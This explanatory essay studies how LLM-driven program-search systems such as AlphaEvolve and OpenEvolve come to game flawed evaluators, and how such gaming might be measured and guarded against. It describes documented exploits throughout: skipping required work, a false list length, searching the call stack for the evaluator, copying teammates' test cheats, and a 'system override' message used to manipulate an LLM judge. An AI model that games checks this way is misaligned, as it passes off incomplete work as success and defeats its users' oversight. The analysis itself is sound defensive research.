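Suppose the evaluator for the invented packing task counts bins but doesn't check that every item is in one. A rule that packs the first item of each sequence and ignores the rest uses one bin per sequence and scores −2, while a rule that packs every item can't score better than −4. The exploit then spreads in five steps.

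1. The evaluator runs the rule, finds no error and returns −2.
2. The system stores the rule as the best program in its database.
3. Selection makes it a parent. Under FunSearch's sampling formula, a lead of two bins makes it about 485 million times as likely to be drawn as the best honest rule, even at the loosest setting.
4. The next prompt presents it as the program to improve. FunSearch would put it last and label it an improved version, while AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve would print −2 above its code.
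5. The generator writes variations. Those that still ignore most of the items also score −2 and enter the database. A variation that packs every item scores −4 at best, so it looks like a step backward.

The last step makes the damage hard to undo, because the search would have to accept a lower score to return to the real task.

Islands delay the spread, but resets eventually copy the exploit to other islands. If one of FunSearch's ten islands contains it, that island survives the reset, and each of the five restarted islands has a one-in-five chance of starting from it. On average, the number of affected islands roughly doubles at every four-hour reset, so the exploit would usually reach all ten within a day.

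Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), warn that a single inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search "effectively meaningless". The user then gets a useless best program and wastes the budget spent after it appeared.

### One transaction out of 100

Oved and colleagues found an exploit like this on a database task, one of five on which they ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each. Transactions that use the same data have to wait for one another, so their order affects the makespan, the time the whole batch takes. Each program had to order 100 transactions in each of three workloads, and its score was a million divided by one plus the makespan.

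The evaluator checked only that the returned list was a permutation of the transaction numbers in that list. This check catches repeats but not omissions, so a list with a single transaction passes.

| System | Score of best program in 40 runs | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

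AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99, which gave it about four times the highest earlier score. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced this exploit. At that rate, one run would have a 5% chance of producing it, and three runs would have about a 14% chance.

The two runs also inflated AdaEvolve's average score per run, which was 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploits scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would have put it last.

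OpenEvolve's exploit is harder to spot. Its best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two. It scored 13% more than EvoX's best program, which looks like ordinary progress, whereas a fourfold jump is more likely to be checked. EvoX ranked last, although its best program was the only one that did the whole task.

The evaluator didn't check whether the schedule included every transaction, which would take about one line of code. The task comes from a benchmark by a group at Berkeley. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the same group, call it "straightforward" to check whether a load-balancing algorithm schedules all its tasks. Such a check is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it. Oved and colleagues left the false scores in their tables to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

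### A compression rule that kept everything

A language model reading a long text stores intermediate results for every token in memory called the KV cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for deciding which tokens to keep when most of the cache has to be discarded. They scored each rule by the model's accuracy on a set of long-text tasks after the rule had shrunk the cache.

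Each rule had to return the positions of the *k* most important tokens. In two of four runs, the best program ended with the first of these lines when it needed the second.

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # every position, reordered
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # only the k best positions
```

Without the `[-k:]` at the end, the rule keeps the whole cache. The evaluator didn't compare the number of returned positions with the limit, so it tested the model with its full memory and gave both programs 95.6, the same score as no compression. That was suspicious for programs meant to discard most of the cache, so the team added code to inspect which tokens the rules kept, and found that they kept all of them.

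Poudel and colleagues then made the evaluator check the length, repaired both programs and retested them in a setting that discards 88% of the cache. One scored 68.2, close to several existing methods, and the other scored 27.0. The false scores had made both rules look equally perfect, although one was mediocre and the other very poor.

The problem returned in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 the best program was legitimate and scored about 90.7. By iteration 1,264 it had been replaced by a program that scored about 96 and again dropped `[-k:]`. This time the change was in code that the model wasn't supposed to edit. OpenEvolve didn't enforce the comments that marked which part of the program was open to changes, though the team had assumed it did. The default prompt never mentioned these markers, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in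 the file. The length check can't have been in force either, or the program would have failed.

OpenEvolve's selection rules favored the exploit. A new program replaces the one in its MAP-Elites grid cell if it scores higher, and these runs chose parents with 70% weight on fitness and 30% on recency, so a new top scorer had an advantage on both. A rule that didn't use the exploit could hardly have regained the top score, since it would have had to beat a model with its full memory. The search didn't keep the program without the exploit, so the team reported the result from iteration 1,073 and discarded the later one.

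### A list with a false length

The third case comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 11 mathematicians who had access to AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments in that time. One participant said that AlphaEvolve had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length".

In Python, `len(points)` calls the `__len__` method of `points`. A program can therefore return an object whose `__len__` method gives a false length, as in this invented example.

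```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

If the evaluator scores a set of points by its length, a program can define a new list class whose length is always 1,000, and an empty list of that class will score 1,000. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the evaluator runs the program's own code when it measures the length. Checking that the object is a list might not help, since Python's usual test also accepts the new class. The evaluator would have to accept only Python's built-in list type, or count the elements itself.

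Bäuerle and colleagues don't say how the participant noticed. Participants seldom judged a run by reading its programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They relied mostly on the score chart, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. An empty set of points with a score of 1,000 would be much easier to spot in a picture than in the code.

### How often does this happen?

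Bäuerle and colleagues call such exploits "a frequent failure pattern" in AlphaEvolve experiments. They don't give a rate, but several of them helped build AlphaEvolve and so have little reason to exaggerate the problem. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, the cause was often cheating.

Fixing one flaw often isn't enough, because another may turn up in the next run. Participants typically started an exploratory run, watched it, and restarted it with a changed evaluator. One participant recorded a series of short runs on a single matrix problem before the first run that lasted several days. Another said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". During setup, a second model checked each experiment for known weaknesses, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the search.

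Georgiev and colleagues had a similar experience across their 67 mathematical problems. They say the choice of evaluator, which they call a "verifier", is critical to the quality of the results. They report a "cheating phenomenon" that came mainly from approximate checks and unreliable calls to cheap language models.

An approximate check might test whether a function is never negative by evaluating it at a limited number of points. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number, so a check at whole numbers would find no problem, even though the function is negative halfway between them.

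Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's coauthors, gives another example in a blog post copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so their distances to any other corner were nearly identical.

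Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to divide the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Shrinking that side to a tenth of its length now makes the penalty 100 times larger. They had to add similar protections to other problems.

- To find cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units. Otherwise, nearly parallel cylinders could have exploited rounding errors far away.
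- To find points that form no convex polygon of a given size, they rejected any set with two points too close together or three points almost on a line.
- To find the largest sofa that fits around a corner, they counted only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor at all times. A check at separate moments would have let the sofa pass through the walls in between.

Evaluators that call a language model have a different weakness, because a program can manipulate the model through its prompt. In a logic puzzle from the same paper, which a reader quotes in the comments on Tao's post, a program had to find a prize by questioning a model that was playing a character. The evolved program got a perfect score by telling the model that a system override was in effect and that it must now tell the truth.

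Such exploits are much older than language models. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of surprising AI behavior, following an earlier collection from work on evolutionary algorithms and artificial life, and argued that modern models can make the old failures worse.

### Other documented cases

Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve and two similar systems on ten computer-systems tasks and found exploits in at least four. For each exploit, the last column of the table below gives a check that would have caught it.

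| Task | What the program did | Missing check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread the parts of a large model, called experts, evenly across processors | Gave zero weight to 97% of the experts | Every expert has at least one copy |
| Send data cheaply between cloud servers | Left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% | All the data arrives |
| Place models on processors with limited memory | Deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on | The evaluator applies its own copy of the limit |
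| Coordinate several AI agents | Skipped one stage of the evaluation | Every stage ran |

Most of these programs raised their scores by leaving out work. The same happened with the transactions and, in a way, with the compression rule. A measure of cost or speed rewards doing less unless the evaluator also checks that the job is complete.

Other programs changed how the evaluator measured success. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for programs that train a language model to a target loss, or prediction error, as fast as possible. Some evolved programs tampered with the core scientific code. The evaluator now uses its own loss function, because a program that can redefine its loss can reach any target without training a better model.

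Gergely Bérczi's *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a subtler flaw. Bérczi wanted AlphaEvolve to find a quantity that measures progress as a step-by-step procedure simplifies a geometric singularity. The data given to the programs happened to include how many new surfaces the procedure had created so far. In the first few runs, the programs used that number as a clock, producing a countdown that falls at every step but contains no information about the singularity.

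An exploit can also go unnoticed until after the results are public. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that wrote code for graphics processors, with reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the programs found that they exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that in a number of cases the flaw had let its system avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI later built a new benchmark, which it presents in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

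Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a memory flaw of this general type. A program that does nothing can pass if the evaluator reads its answer from reused memory that still holds the correct output of an earlier program. It isn't clear whether Sakana AI's system exploited the same flaw.

### When a high score is a real result

If the evaluator checks exactly the property the user wants, a high score can come only from a real result. AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is an example. Google announced that the system had found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications (quoted in a Lean community discussion, 2025). The previous best, Strassen's 1969 method applied twice, needs 49.

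The evaluator can check such a method without trying it on any matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the answer should be a particular sum of products, each multiplying an entry of the first matrix by an entry of the second. The evaluator expands the method and compares its coefficients with the correct values. There are 16 × 16 = 256 possible products for each entry, which makes 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients in total. If they all match, the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

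Even when a definition is exact, the code that applies it can have bugs, as the false list length shows. But the result here is a short list of 48 products that anyone can check with separate software, so a false result would probably be caught soon.

Researchers can also search with an approximate evaluator and certify the result afterward. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the evolved program ran for about five hours per evaluation and returned an upper bound on how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply very large matrices grows with their size. A separate step then converted the solution to exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the safe direction, so rounding errors couldn't make the bound look better than it was. A final check like this prevents a false claim, but it can't recover any time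 the search spent exploiting the evaluator's flaws.

Exact scores also tend to guide the search less. For the touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the pairs that touch, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. The distance score rewards near misses, which also makes it easier to exploit.

A single score can sometimes both identify valid solutions and rank invalid ones. One problem was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N without any pair breaking a certain rule. Georgiev and colleagues scored each set by the fraction of numbers it included, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The fraction is never more than 1, so a single bad pair brings the score to zero or below. A positive score therefore guarantees a valid set, and an invalid set with fewer bad pairs scores better than one with more.

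In other problems, an exact evaluator limits what the search can find. To count how often points lie exactly on lines, Georgiev and colleagues restricted their first experiments to points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This avoided rounding errors but excluded arrangements that can't exist on such a grid.

### Which tasks have exact evaluators?

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but that only some areas of science have one. It lists algorithms, proofs, code, compiler optimization and benchmarks as suitable. The list is too broad if it is meant to cover only areas with exact evaluators, because the transaction scheduler was code written for a benchmark and its evaluator was not exact. It is more useful to ask how many of the user's requirements the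 evaluator can check.

| Task | What the evaluator can check | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite mathematical objects, such as cap sets and matrix multiplication methods | Every condition in the definition | Bugs in the checking code |
| Formal proofs | Every step, with a proof checker | The formal statement may not mean what the user intended |
| Shapes with real-number coordinates | Every condition, if the evaluator uses exact arithmetic or safe margins | Rounding errors and tolerances |
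| Rules for packing or scheduling | Results on the test inputs | Poor results on other inputs |
| Computer systems | Speed or cost in a simulator, and any requirements that someone has written down | Forgotten requirements, or a simulator that differs from the real system |
| Rewriting arbitrary database queries | Results on test data | The new query may differ on other data, and no general method can decide whether two queries are equivalent |
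| Simplicity, style and other matters of judgment | A model's or a person's opinion | The search may learn to please the judge |

Checking examples exactly doesn't prove a general rule. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), Bérczi stresses that AlphaEvolve isn't proving theorems when it finds a pattern that holds in every tested case. Mathematicians still have to supply the proof and design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

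For packing and scheduling rules, a score can mislead even when the evaluator has no bug. The evaluator may correctly measure the number of bins or the cost on a test input, but the user wants a rule that works on new inputs. Cheng and colleagues found that a scheduler for cheap cloud servers did worse on unseen workloads when they evolved it on a single pattern of server availability. Testing on more varied patterns reduced the problem.

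## Does the pressure to game the score come from selection or from the model reading feedback?

Either selection or feedback can cause score gaming alone, at least in settings simpler than program search. Evolutionary systems without a language model have exploited flaws in their evaluators for decades. Language models that read feedback from a flawed evaluator also drift toward what it rewards, even when nothing selects among their answers. Nobody appears to have separated the two causes inside a system like AlphaEvolve or OpenEvolve. On the evidence so far, the model's knowledge and prompt probably determine how soon the first exploit appears, and selection probably determines how far it spreads during the run.

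### What each explanation predicts

If the pressure comes from selection, the generator only has to write an exploit by accident now and then, without responding to scores. A generator that makes random edits should then produce exploits too, and hiding the scores from a language model should change little.

If the pressure comes from feedback, the model is more likely to write an exploit when its prompt includes scores, error messages or earlier successes. Exploits should then appear even without a population of programs, and become more common as the prompt includes more information about what the evaluator rewards.

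The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how selection and feedback could work together. Let u be the chance that a proposal contains an exploit when its parent doesn't, and r the chance when its parent does. Suppose r is 0.8, because a generator that edits a program usually keeps most of it. If the system picks parents at random from its database, the share of exploits settles at u / (1 − r + u). The table gives the share of proposals that contain an exploit.

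| Parent | u = 1/1,000 | u = 1/20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the initial program | 0.1% | 5% |
| Random program from the database | 0.5% in the long run | 20% in the long run |
| Always the best program | 80%, after about 1,000 proposals | 80%, after about 20 proposals |

Feedback can raise u, the rate at which the model produces new exploits, so the first exploit appears sooner. Selection does not change u, but it puts the exploit into every later prompt. When u is small, exploits remain negligible unless selection favors them.

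### Exploits without a language model

Selection alone has a long record of producing candidates that game the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Most of their systems make random changes to candidates and keep the ones that score well.

One of them, GenProg, repairs faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Its repair of a sorting program always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order. This resembles the transaction scheduler that skipped 99 transactions out of 100. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. In another project, the evaluator compared each program's output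 with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and to the rest of the population.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They exploited the simulator by applying a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

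Some exploits look planned even when no language model is involved. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop replicating during the test. After he randomized the inputs, they evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterward. The same behavior from a language model would look like deliberate deception, but here it came from random mutation and survival. An ingenious exploit is therefore weak evidence that a generator understood the evaluator.

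Lehman and colleagues explain that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, so random edits can reach many exploits before they reach a real solution. But we can't tell from their anecdotes how often this happens, because they collected only surprising cases, chosen from 90 submissions. Random edits also take little compute, so systems that use them can try far more candidates than AlphaEvolve's few thousand. An exploit that needs several coordinated lines of code may be easy for a language model to write but too hard for random edits to find.

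### Feedback without selection

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of feedback alone. One copy of a model revised a college application essay, and another copy gave it comments and scores from 1 to 10. The new version always replaced the old one, whatever its score. This ran for five rounds, starting from each of 23 essays written by people. Human readers then scored the essays using the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

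With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but human readers rated its essays higher in later rounds, so the gap was smaller.

Pan and colleagues let the writer and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly departed from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so it didn't simply grow with the amount of material in the prompt. They suspect that two copies of one model with the same context make the same mistakes about what the criteria mean.

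This result carries over only partly to program search. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, roughly agreed with the human readers, so the revised essays didn't fool the model on a fresh reading. The inflation depended on the judge having read the earlier exchange, and an evaluator made of ordinary code has no such history. The risk is greater when a model grades programs within a continuing conversation.

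Experiments with code tests give closer evidence. In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models solved competition programming problems and revised their answers over up to eight further turns, seeing one failed test after each attempt. On 184 problems, the team swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program failed both. There was no selection among the attempts, and the team measured the results on hidden tests with correct answers.

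All six models solved fewer problems after revising than at their first attempt, and for most of them the largest drop came in the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse with the wrong tests but kept improving with correct ones, so the wrong tests caused its decline rather than the repeated rewriting.

For most of the models, 40% to 70% of the harmful changes were what Chen and colleagues call semantic drift, in which the program starts to solve a different problem that makes the wrong test look right. Many others changed the program's general logic to fit the test. Hard-coding the expected answer was less common, except in one model trained by reinforcement learning, where it made up about half of the harmful changes. Training raised that model's number of harmful changes from 229 to 855, but the number fell to 85 when the training included examples with wrong tests.

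Trusting a wrong test isn't necessarily gaming it, since a programmer might also assume the test was right. The resulting program still fits the evaluator and fails the task. The bigger difference is that the swapped tests marked correct programs as wrong, which gave the model a reason to change them. Most of the flaws in AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve runs instead let incomplete programs pass. A scheduler that includes every transaction produces no error message that hints at skipping any, so feedback gives the model less reason to skip them until a program that does so appears in the prompt.

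### When a successful exploit is in the prompt

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this case using teams of AI agents with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special-casing test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could read a shared record of code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". A program that passed the visible tests got the "accepted" label, even if it passed by cheating.

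When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When a single cheat by a teammate appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The most useful results for program search come from versions that changed one part of the record at a time, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the table, "sentence" refers to a statement to the agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

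| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Empty record, no sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Empty record, with the sentence | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, no label and no sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with the sentence but no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with the sentence and an "accepted" label | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The code itself had a large effect even when nothing marked it as successful. Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission and the code supplies a working method. Rejecting a cheat left its method in the record, and when an AI reviewer refused nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat there still cheated.

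A prompt that contains a high-scoring exploit resembles this record. In both cases the weights are fixed and the prompt contains code that beat a flawed check, and a score printed above the code plays much the same role as the label. If the comparison holds, hiding scores would reduce copying without stopping it, so FunSearch, which prints no scores, would still be exposed to copied exploits. Whether the program came from the same model also matters little. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate.

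These differences have opposing effects. Vaid's agents could read the faulty test, but they knew the rule, so cheating meant breaking an instruction. In program search, the system asks the generator to improve the parent, often without showing it the evaluator. The generator can keep an exploit in the parent while following its instructions, which should make copying easier.

However, Vaid's agents could never pass honestly, which gave them a stronger reason to cheat than in an evolutionary search, where honest programs usually get reasonable scores. Seeing others fail seems to matter, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none did when the record was empty.

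Vaid's teams also had no selection, since the record showed everyone's latest code whether or not it had passed, but cheating still spread. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating depends heavily on the task.

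With Vaid's two main rates, u = 0.04 and r = 0.94, the earlier formula gives a long-run exploit share of 40% even when parents are chosen at random. This is only a rough estimate, because the record listed several programs and the formula assumes one parent. But it suggests that a generator that copies exploits readily enough could fill much of a database with them even if selection didn't favor them.

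Some models copy cheats much less. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. A model like that might remove an exploit from a parent program if it recognized it. Selection could still favor the exploit, because the repaired program would score lower.

### Exploits from a single prompt

A model may also write an exploit in its first answer, before any selection or feedback. This is easy to confuse with the effects of selection or feedback, because a long search gives the model many chances to do it.

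One program seems to have come from the model's general knowledge of how people write evaluation code. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program for the Cloudcast task that searched for its evaluator while running. The program looked among the functions that had called it for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", and tried to use the matches to score several plans and submit the best. Random edits would hardly ever produce this. Earlier results in the prompt may have encouraged it, but the model didn't need them to know the trick.

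In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using regulations. They built 72 simulated environments from real and invented rules, each with known loopholes. A model proposed strategies to earn points under the rules, and a second model simulated the outcome. Three methods without any training could each try 60 strategies per environment.

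- Best-of-N sampling sends one prompt many times.
- IterPrompt adds a new rule to the prompt whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, to close that loophole.
- EvoPrompt picks two high-scoring strategies as parents, asks the model to combine and change them, and keeps the best of the population.

The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Invented rules, realistic setting | Invented rules, fictional setting |
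| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| IterPrompt | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Evolutionary search found clearly more loopholes than repeated sampling in only one of the three sets. The frozen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already write most of these loopholes from a single prompt. However, these methods aren't a clean test of selection or feedback, because IterPrompt's feedback blocks exploits that the model has already found, while a program-search prompt shows them as successes.

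Liu and colleagues also asked the model directly to hack the system and find a loophole, and it often refused. When the prompt asked for a high score instead, it almost never refused, though many of its strategies exploited loopholes. For the direct requests, they measured only refusal, so the results don't show whether asking outright would find more loopholes than evolutionary search. Program-search prompts also ask for a better score, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests probably gives little protection against gaming the score.

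There is less evidence from program search itself. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve with 8,000 independent samples per task, and checked the winning programs from both approaches for exploits. On transaction scheduling, 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs ended with a best program that skipped transactions. AdaEvolve's exploit scored about five times as much as the expected best of the independent samples. That expected best was around 4,200, about what a schedule that includes every transaction scores, so independent sampling probably didn't find the exploit.

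That doesn't show that evolution made the discovery more likely. The 120 runs made 24,000 proposals in total, so if each run that ended with an exploit discovered it once, the rate was about 1 in 8,000. If independent sampling had the same rate, it would find no exploit 37% of the time.

The effect on how exploits spread is clearer. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Oved and colleagues attribute the spread to selection. Their prompts also showed the model the winning programs, so the exploit may have spread partly because the model tends to copy the examples that selection supplied.

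### The missing experiment

A direct test would run one program-search system in four versions, with selection on or off and scores visible or hidden.

| | Scores hidden | Scores printed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents chosen at random | Baseline | Effect of reading scores |
| Parents chosen by score | Effect of selection | Both effects together |

With selection off, the system would still store programs and ask the generator to edit one, but it would choose the program at random. Hiding the scores would require removing anything that reveals them, including the order of the programs, headings such as "top programs" and FunSearch's phrase "Improved version of".

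The evaluator would need a deliberate flaw, such as the packing evaluator's missing check for unpacked items. A second evaluator without the flaw would check every program, but its results would stay out of the database and the prompts. Researchers could then measure u and r separately in each version. If reading scores helps the generator find exploits, u should rise when the prompts include them. If selection explains the spread, the share of exploits should jump when the system chooses parents by score, even if u and r stay the same.

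Hiding scores wouldn't remove all feedback, because the programs themselves still go back to the model. A fifth version with seed-reset sampling would show how often the model writes the exploit from the initial program alone.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. The Contexto word game experiment varied selection while keeping the ranks hidden, but it measured how fast the search succeeded. Yang and Shi hid the score only in reset runs and measured held-out accuracy. Neither experiment planted a flaw or counted exploits.

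The number of tokens needed may explain the gap. If exploits appeared in 2.5% of runs in one version and 5% in another, about as rarely as on transaction scheduling, an experiment would need roughly 900 runs per version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The evolutionary runs that Oved and colleagues priced used about 4.9 million tokens each on average, so four versions would need more than 17 billion. With a flaw that appeared in 30% of runs in one version and 50% in another, the experiment would need only about 90 runs per version, or less than 2 billion tokens in total. But if the flaw is too easy to find, the generator may exploit it in its first few answers in every version, leaving no difference to measure in how soon exploits appear.

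## Can the return path be narrowed or guarded, and at what cost?

Users can narrow the return path and put checks around it, but each measure stops only some kinds of gaming. The best-supported measures are hiding the scoring code and testing the final program on data that the search never used. Their drawbacks depend mostly on whether the evaluator has test cases that a program could fit.

### How much can the evaluator convey?

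One way to measure the return path is to count the bits it carries. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and ten bits can single out one item from 1,024. The table gives the maximum number of bits that each kind of feedback can convey about the evaluator in one round.

| What returns | Upper limit |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the new program beat the best so far | 1 bit |
| One program chosen from 1,000 | about 10 bits |
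| Two programs chosen from 1,000 and put in order, as in FunSearch | about 20 bits |
| A score between 0 and 1, printed to three decimals | about 10 bits |
| An error trace of 1,000 characters | about 6,600 bits |

Real feedback usually conveys less information. A score the model could have predicted adds little, and so does a familiar error such as division by zero.

The length of the returned program doesn't add to the information the evaluator contributes, because the model wrote the program. Suppose the model has written 1,000 programs of 5,000 characters each and the system returns one. Anyone who had all 1,000 could identify it from a number between 1 and 1,000, so the evaluator contributed only that number. A frozen model has no record of what it wrote, so it needs the full text to edit the program. But that text came from the model and its earlier prompts, and it reflects the test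 cases only through earlier selections.

A long prompt can therefore contain very little information about the evaluator. The example prompt from Novikov and colleagues prints six scores above the two programs. Two of the scores are averages of the others, so if all six lie between 0 and 1, together they convey at most about 40 bits.

### Why does repeated scoring lead to overfitting?

The total information returned grows with the number of rounds, because each program builds on earlier selections. Suppose an evaluator has 20 yes-or-no questions, and a program returns a fixed list of 20 answers. In each round the model changes a different answer, and the system keeps the change if the score rises. After 20 rounds every answer is right. Each round returned at most one bit, but the program now contains the whole answer key. On new questions it does no better than guessing.

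Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, uses the total number of bits to limit how far a measured score can exceed the true one:

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

Here r is the largest excess the formula allows, k is the total number of bits returned, N is the number of test cases, B is the range of possible scores, and β is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Gallego gives the example of a search with 10 rounds and three test cases. If the evaluator returns only whether each program beat the best so far, k is 10. If it returns three 64-bit numbers per round, k is 1,920. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the excess is at most a tenth of the range, the evaluator would need about 530 test cases with the yes-or-no feedback and about 67,000 with the numerical feedback. With only three test cases, neither kind of feedback gives a useful guarantee.

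The formula covers the worst case, in which the model uses every bit to fit the test. A measured speed also contains far fewer than 64 useful bits. Most real searches should overfit much less than that worst case, so the formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting results.

### Reporting only clear improvements

The idea of withholding small changes in a score comes from machine-learning competitions. On Kaggle, teams submit predictions, and a public leaderboard scores them on part of a hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit the leaderboard. A team submits many lists of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each list it keeps is slightly better than chance on the scored labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

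Blum and Hardt simulated this with 4,000 labels that counted for the leaderboard and 8,000 that didn't. By a rough calculation, combining 1,000 random lists would produce one that is about 61% accurate on the first group but only 50% accurate on the second.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Under a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder, the reported score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce.

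The Ladder works because most rounds return nothing new. The timing and values of the few reported improvements are enough to reconstruct everything the leaderboard reported. With a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's counting method limits the information returned to at most about 180 bits, while printing every score to three decimals could return 10,000. Raising the number of submissions to 100,000 increases the Ladder's limit only to about 260 bits. Reducing the margin to 0.01 increases it to about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions, so a finer margin raises the limit much more than a longer run does.

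Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through the Ladder. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not that it helped.

An evolutionary search could use the same rule, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. The rule would have to cover the choice of parents as well as the printed scores, since that choice also returns information. It would probably slow the search, because the strongest optimizers in the study of 15 models by Zhang and colleagues made frequent small improvements, which a wide margin would hide.

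A search with islands may also need more test data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and ten islands that each kept their own best score would resemble ten accounts.

The Ladder also doesn't protect against bugs in the evaluator. The scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions scored about four times the previous best, so the Ladder would have reported its score immediately.

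### Separate test data

A simpler guard is to score the final program on cases that the search never used. Novikov and colleagues did this in two of AlphaEvolve's engineering projects.

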